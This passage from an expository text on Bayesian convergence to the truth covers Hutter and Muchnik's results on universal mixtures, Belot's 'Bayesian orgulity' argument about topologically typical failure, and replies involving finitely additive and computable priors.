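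It seemed natural that the forecasts would converge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, and a textbook contained a proof of this. But the proof had an error, and Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal a Priori Probability*, asked whether the claim was true. Hutter and Muchnik showed that it is false for some universal mixtures. (There are many such mixtures, because we can choose different universal computers and weights.)

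This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem. Each random sequence has probability zero under a fair coin, so the mixture can fail on some of them without affecting the probability of success. If the mixture were computable, a program could approximate the sum of squared differences from below, and any sequence with an infinite sum would fail a test. But the mixture's forecast is a ratio of two probabilities that we can only approximate from below. As those estimates rise, the ratio can go up or down, so this argument doesn't give a test.

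Hutter and Muchnik's construction resembles our example with Omega:

1. Start with any universal mixture M and write a sequence α one digit at a time. Write 0 if M gives the resulting string of n digits a probability of at most 1/2^n, and otherwise write 1. In both cases, M gives the new string a probability of at most 1/2^n, so α is random for a fair coin by Levin's theorem.
2. Read as a binary number, α has rising approximations, as Omega does. A program can therefore approximate from below a hypothesis that gives fair-coin probabilities to sets of sequences below α and no probability to those above it. Call this hypothesis ν.
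3. Suppose the first m outcomes match α, and the next two digits of α are 01. Any sequence below α that has matched it so far must continue with a 0, so ν gives the next 0 a probability of 1.
4. Every sequence that continues with 00 is below α, so ν gives the first m outcomes a probability of at least 1/2^(m + 2). M gives them at most 1/2^m, which is four times as much.
5. Make a new mixture with a weight of 8/9 on ν and 1/9 on M. It is still universal, because it contains M. After those m outcomes, the odds in favor of ν over M are at least 8 to 4, so the new mixture gives the next 0 a probability of at least 2/3.

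Since α is random, the digits 01 come next about a quarter of the time. The new mixture's forecasts therefore keep returning to 2/3 or more and never settle at 1/2. Each time this happens, the next outcome is a 0, so the mixture gains on the fair coin. But its Bayes factor against the fair coin can't grow without limit on a random sequence, so it must lose these gains elsewhere.

Putting a weight of 8/9 on such a contrived hypothesis may seem unfair, but Hutter and Muchnik also give a second proof that needs only an arbitrarily small weight on a different hypothesis. That proof shows that at least one of the original and altered mixtures must fail on α, but it doesn't identify which one.

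Lattimore and Hutter proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture* that no universal mixture succeeds on every random sequence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) had still listed whether any does as an open question.

### A mixture that converges

Hutter and Muchnik also found a mixture, W, that converges on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for some computable measure. W includes all computable measures, but it restricts hypotheses whose probabilities add up to less than 1. It uses such a hypothesis for strings of length n only if the hypothesis gives those strings a total probability of more than 1 − 1/n. For example, if the total is always 0.7, W uses the hypothesis for strings of up to three outcomes and then drops it. W also drops ν, because ν's total probability, α, is less than 1. Rescaling ν so that its total is 1 wouldn't keep it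 in W, because a program could then no longer approximate it from below.

A program can still approximate W from below, but W is not universal. On some strings, W's probability is smaller than M's by as large a factor as we like, so we can't substitute W for M in Levin's theorem. With probability one, W's forecasts converge about as well as M's. Hutter and Muchnik prove that W's forecasts also converge on individual random sequences, but they give no rate.

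We also lack an exact description of the sequences on which universal mixtures succeed. Hutter and Muchnik show that every universal mixture converges on some sequences that aren't random for the measure in question. According to Huttegger and colleagues, nobody has yet found a notion of randomness that matches the success set in Solomonoff's theorem.

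## Whether a Bayesian may be certain of success

Lévy's theorem implies that an agent who wonders whether a sequence has some property is certain, before seeing any outcomes, that their credence will converge to the truth. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013; "orgulity" means pride) argues that this certainty is a defect. For some properties, the agent's credence fails to converge to the truth on almost all sequences, in a sense of "almost all" that doesn't depend on anyone's prior, yet the agent must give zero credence to this failure.

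Bayesians are certain of success only on questions that the whole sequence of tosses would settle. If they had to work out from the tosses whether a coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter, they would admit that they might never know.

### What "typical" means in topology

A set of sequences is nowhere dense if we can extend every string to one that no sequence in the set begins with. An example is the set of sequences in which the second toss matches the first, the fourth matches the third, and so on. We can add outcomes to any string until some pair doesn't match, and then no continuation belongs to the set.

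A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. A property is topologically typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

Meagre sets resemble sets of probability zero in that a union of countably many of them is still meagre, and the set of all sequences is not meagre. Belot also explains meagre sets with a game in which two players take turns forever, each adding a string of any length to a sequence. A set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that keeps the resulting sequence out of it, whatever the first player does.

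### A case where failure is typical

Suppose an agent wants to know whether the outcomes will be all 0s from some point on. No finite record can settle this. The agent puts half the prior on a fair coin and half on a process that makes N fair tosses and then produces only 0s. N is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8, and so on. The agent's initial credence in "eventually all 0s" is therefore 1/2.

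If toss n lands 1, the process must have made at least n fair tosses, which has probability 1/2^n. The agent's credence in "eventually all 0s" is then 1/(2^n + 1). If the next n + 1 outcomes are all 0, the possibility that N is exactly n gives the whole record as much probability as the fair coin does. Larger values of N add a little more, so the credence is above 1/2 again.

We can use this to build a sequence with 1s on tosses 1, 4, 10, 22 and so on:

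1 00 1 00000 1 00000000000 1 ...

The hypothesis is false because the sequence contains infinitely many 1s, but the agent's credence in it keeps rising back above 50%. The credence is about 33% after the first toss, 58% after the third, 6% after the fourth, 57% after the ninth and 0.1% after the tenth.

The agent's credence also crosses 1/2 infinitely often on a typical sequence. We can extend any string with a 1, which brings the credence below 1/2, and then with enough 0s to bring it back above. So for any number k, the sequences on which the credence crosses 1/2 fewer than k times form a nowhere dense set. The union of these countably many sets is meagre, and a typical sequence lies outside it. The agent gives zero credence to the set of sequences on which the crossings never end.

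Belot proves this for any countable set of sequences that includes a continuation of every string, and for any agent who is "open-minded" about whether the actual sequence is in the set. An agent is open-minded if, whatever outcomes she has seen so far, some further outcomes would raise her credence that the sequence is in the set to at least 1/2, and others would lower it below 1/2. An agent who was certain that the coin is fair would do better, failing only on the countably many sequences that end in 0s forever. But every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, including at least one continuation of every string.

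Non-Bayesian methods of guessing have the same difficulty. Belot complains that Bayesians, unlike people who use other methods, can't coherently admit that their method might fail.

One might reply that rational agents shouldn't be open-minded in this sense. Belot imagines tracking a moon of Saturn whose motion is probably chaotic but may be periodic, and finds it implausible that a rational agent must treat some finite record as settling which it is. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, gives an example where a finite record reasonably settles such a question. Suppose an agent is sure that a coin's bias is a fraction, and gives positive credence to each fraction from 0 to 1. Once the agent has seen a 0 and a 1, they are certain that the outcomes will never become constant. Huttegger also points out that nobody can be open-minded about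 everything, because a prior can't give positive credence to every sequence.

Belot's second example applies to all priors. A forecaster gives a probability of snow each day. We group the days by whether the forecast is at least 1/2 or lower, and in each group we compare the average forecast with how often it snows. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that the difference in each group will tend to zero. But if it snows exactly when the forecast is below 1/2, the forecasts are badly wrong on average. We can extend any finite weather record with enough such days to make the averages badly wrong, so in a typical sequence this happens infinitely often.

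### Why the random sequences are meagre

The conflict between topology and probability is sharpest for the set of Martin-Löf random sequences, which has probability one under the fair-coin measure but is meagre.

To prove this, take any string of n outcomes. Adding 9n ones makes the frequency of 1s at least 0.9, and then adding 90n zeros lowers it to 0.1 or less. We can repeat this, so for any k, the sequences whose frequency swings this way fewer than k times form a nowhere dense set. On a typical sequence, the frequency therefore swings between these values infinitely often and has no limit. Every sequence that is random for a fair coin has a limiting frequency of 1/2, so the random sequences all lie in a meagre set.

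We can replace 0.9 and 0.1 with values as close to 1 and 0 as we like. An agent with exchangeable credences is certain that the frequency will approach a limit, but on a typical sequence the frequency keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1.

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando proves that the random sequences are meagre for every computable prior that gives all strings positive credence. The proof uses the universal test. Every string has a computable continuation with probability zero. This continuation fails the test, so each of the test's sets contains a continuation of every string. The set of sequences outside the tenth set is therefore nowhere dense, even though its probability is at least 1,023/1,024.

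### Which questions are affected

Zaffora Blando also asks how complicated a question must be before failure can be typical. The answers below are for priors that give every string positive credence.

The agent's estimates of a quantity converge to the truth on every sequence if, for any margin of error, finitely many outcomes always determine the quantity to within that margin. One such quantity is the number whose binary digits are the outcomes.

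If finitely many outcomes can confirm a hypothesis whenever it is true, the agent succeeds on typical sequences. The agent can fail only when the hypothesis is false but no finite string of outcomes refutes it, as when the hypothesis is that a 1 will appear and every outcome is 0. Such sequences form a nowhere dense set, because we can extend any string that doesn't refute the hypothesis to one that confirms it. The agent also succeeds on typical sequences if finitely many outcomes can refute the hypothesis whenever it is false, or if some method can decide the hypothesis after changing its answer finitely many times.

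At the next level of complexity, failure can be typical. The hypotheses "eventually all 0s" and "the sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to my prior" are both at this level. An agent with a computable prior is certain of the second hypothesis from the start and remains certain whatever it observes, so it is right on the random sequences and wrong on all the others, which are typical. This example does not require the agent to be open-minded.

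Zaffora Blando also shows that on 1-generic sequences the agent reaches the truth about simpler hypotheses, those that a program can confirm from finitely many outcomes. A sequence is 1-generic if, for every such hypothesis, some beginning of the sequence either confirms it or rules it out. Typical sequences have this property. No 1-generic sequence is random for the agent's prior, so learning doesn't always require randomness. This is consistent with the earlier theorem linking convergence to Schnorr randomness, because that theorem also covers quantities that are infinite on some sequences.

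### Whether topology should guide credence

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues (2018) argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* that the topological standard defeats itself. An agent required to give zero credence to every meagre set would have to be certain in advance that the frequency of 1s will never settle, which is immodest. Even a weaker rule, which would only forbid giving probability one to a meagre set, would rule out the fair-coin prior. Cisewski and colleagues suggest measuring modesty by whether scientists with rival opinions respond to new facts in ways that help to resolve their disputes.

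Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that this misreads Belot, who needs only the claim that agents are sometimes allowed to give a typical failure set positive credence. They compare Belot's claim to de Finetti's argument about a lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Nobody has to consider such a lottery fair, but de Finetti thought a rational person could. Countable additivity forbids it, for the same reason that we couldn't give every second an equal probability in Norton's example of the ball on the dome.

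Nielsen and Stewart's reading makes Belot's argument more plausible, but the argument still needs a link between topology and reasonable doubt. Huttegger sees no such link, since topology is about closeness and limits while probability is about belief. Nielsen and Stewart have some sympathy with this objection, and say that a convincing argument would have to explain when confidence should follow topological typicality. Belot hasn't explained this. We already accept that a set can deserve zero credence even if it has as many members as the set of all sequences, so it isn't obvious why a topologically typical set couldn't deserve zero credence too.

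### Giving up countable additivity

Lévy's theorem assumes countable additivity. In a 2016 reply to Belot, Adam Elga described a prior that is finitely but not countably additive, on which an agent assigns probability one to their credence in a particular hypothesis failing to converge to the truth. So Bayesians who accept such priors need not be certain of success.

De Finetti's lottery shows how this happens. Suppose an agent thinks that a coin's chance of landing 1 will change once, either from 0.1 to 0.9 or from 0.9 to 0.1, and gives each possibility equal credence. The agent treats the toss on which the change occurs as the winning ticket. They are certain that the change will come eventually, but also that it won't come within the next million tosses, or any other number we name.

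Suppose the chance changes from 0.1 to 0.9, and 1s eventually outnumber 0s. At every stage, the agent is certain that the change is still to come, so they conclude that the chance started at 0.9 and will end at 0.1. Once there are 80 more 1s than 0s, the odds in favor of this wrong answer are 9^80 to 1. If the chance changes the other way, the agent makes the opposite mistake. Before the first toss, the agent is therefore certain that they will become more and more confident of something false.

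In *Deceptive Credences*, Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020) deny that initial doubt about success makes an agent modest. This doubt has no effect on later decisions, because credences that approach certainty lead to the same choices whether or not they are right. They call a sequence deceptive for a hypothesis if the agent's credence converges to 1 when the hypothesis is false or to 0 when it is true. In Cisewski and colleagues' variant of Elga's example, the agent's credence stays at 1/2 whatever happens, so the agent isn't deceived but learns nothing about the hypothesis.

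Nielsen and Stewart show that a single finitely additive prior can give positive credence to all of its typical failure sets. One way to construct such a prior is to mix an ordinary prior with a finitely additive probability that gives every typical set probability 1. If the two have equal weight and the ordinary prior is exchangeable, the agent is 50% confident that the frequency of 1s will keep swinging between values close to 0 and values close to 1.

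The second half of this mixture gives probability 1 to every initial string of one particular sequence and probability 0 to every other string, yet it gives the whole sequence probability 0. Gong and colleagues point out that once the outcomes depart from that sequence, only the ordinary prior is left. The agent, who started with a credence of 1/2 that the frequency wouldn't settle, then becomes certain that it will.

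Nielsen and Stewart's other method keeps the ordinary credences about strings but gives every typical set probability 1. The agent's forecast for each toss can match the fair-coin measure exactly, even though the agent is certain that the frequency will never settle. After a million tosses in which the frequency has stayed near 1/2, the agent is still certain of this. We could mix this prior with the fair-coin measure to avoid the initial certainty, but then no finite record would change the agent's credence that the frequency will never settle.

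These results answer Belot's charge as Nielsen and Stewart state it, because the agent gives failure some credence. But it is hard to see why Belot's cautious inquirer, who likes a method but thinks it may fail, would want any of these priors. Agents with these priors either ignore the possibility of failure once they have evidence or can't learn about the hypothesis at all. If Lopez-Wild's argument about finite additivity is right, agents limited to computable credences can't have such priors anyway.

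Dropping countable additivity doesn't always make an agent less certain of success. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, prove that uncountably many merely finitely additive priors still guarantee a strong form of convergence to the truth. For each hypothesis, the agent can exclude a set of sequences with as small a probability as they like, and their credence converges uniformly to the truth on the rest. Khan and colleagues also refute a 2021 theorem by Nielsen that was supposed to identify exactly which priors have this property.

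### Doubt after finitely many tosses

A Bayesian who is certain of eventual success can still doubt that they will be right at any particular time. For example, our agent who wondered about "eventually all 0s" initially has a credence of about 1.8% that they will favor the wrong answer after 10 tosses. The corresponding credence is about 0.06% for 20 tosses, and for 100 it is below 1/2^50 but still not zero.

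Huttegger thinks this finite setting is the one that matters, because we never observe an infinite sequence. If a prior gives every string positive credence, any finite record can continue into a sequence on which the agent succeeds or one on which the agent fails, so the agent can never tell from the data which kind it is observing.

Huttegger therefore proposes to treat two events as the same if they differ only by a set the agent gives zero credence. For example, a fair-coin agent would not distinguish "the outcomes begin 110" from "the outcomes begin 110 and are not all 0s afterwards". The failure set is then identified with the impossible event, so convergence to the truth has no exceptions. He acknowledges that this may look ad hoc, but says it follows from ignoring distinctions that finite observations can't make.

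The limits of observation don't fully justify the proposal, though. For an agent with the fair-coin prior, "eventually all 0s" becomes the same as the impossible event, while the agent in our worked example gives it a credence of 1/2. Both agents can make the same observations, so the difference comes from their priors. Huttegger accepts that the method depends on the prior, but it therefore can't reassure someone who doubts the prior.

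### Failure on non-random sequences

In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando defend the convergence theorems by restricting attention to agents with computable priors. They respond to several sceptical arguments with the match between convergence and randomness described in the previous section. This match gives a principled description of the probability-zero set on which convergence can fail. Each exception has a regularity that an algorithm can detect and that the agent's prior makes vanishingly improbable.

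This is a good reply to the suggestion that the agent is ignoring sequences for no reason. It also weakens the appeal to topology. We saw how to design, for every computable measure, a test in which every set contains a continuation of every string, so typical sequences fail it. There are only countably many computable measures, so a typical sequence isn't random for any of them, and an agent can't avoid the problem by switching to another computable prior.

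But a sceptic can still ask why the actual outcomes should be random relative to this agent's prior. Skyrms answered a similar question by pointing out that the probability in the theorem is the agent's own degree of belief. An agent who gives the failure set zero credence already believes that the actual sequence isn't in it. Skyrms's answer shows that the agent is consistent, but it gives someone with a different prior no reason to share the belief.

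Bob, from the earlier example, is certain that a coin lands 0 with probability 1/3. If the coin is in fact fair, then with probability one the outcomes are non-random relative to his prior, and he never discovers the mistake. These sequences are what we should expect from a fair coin, and calling them non-random shows only that Bob's prior was wrong.
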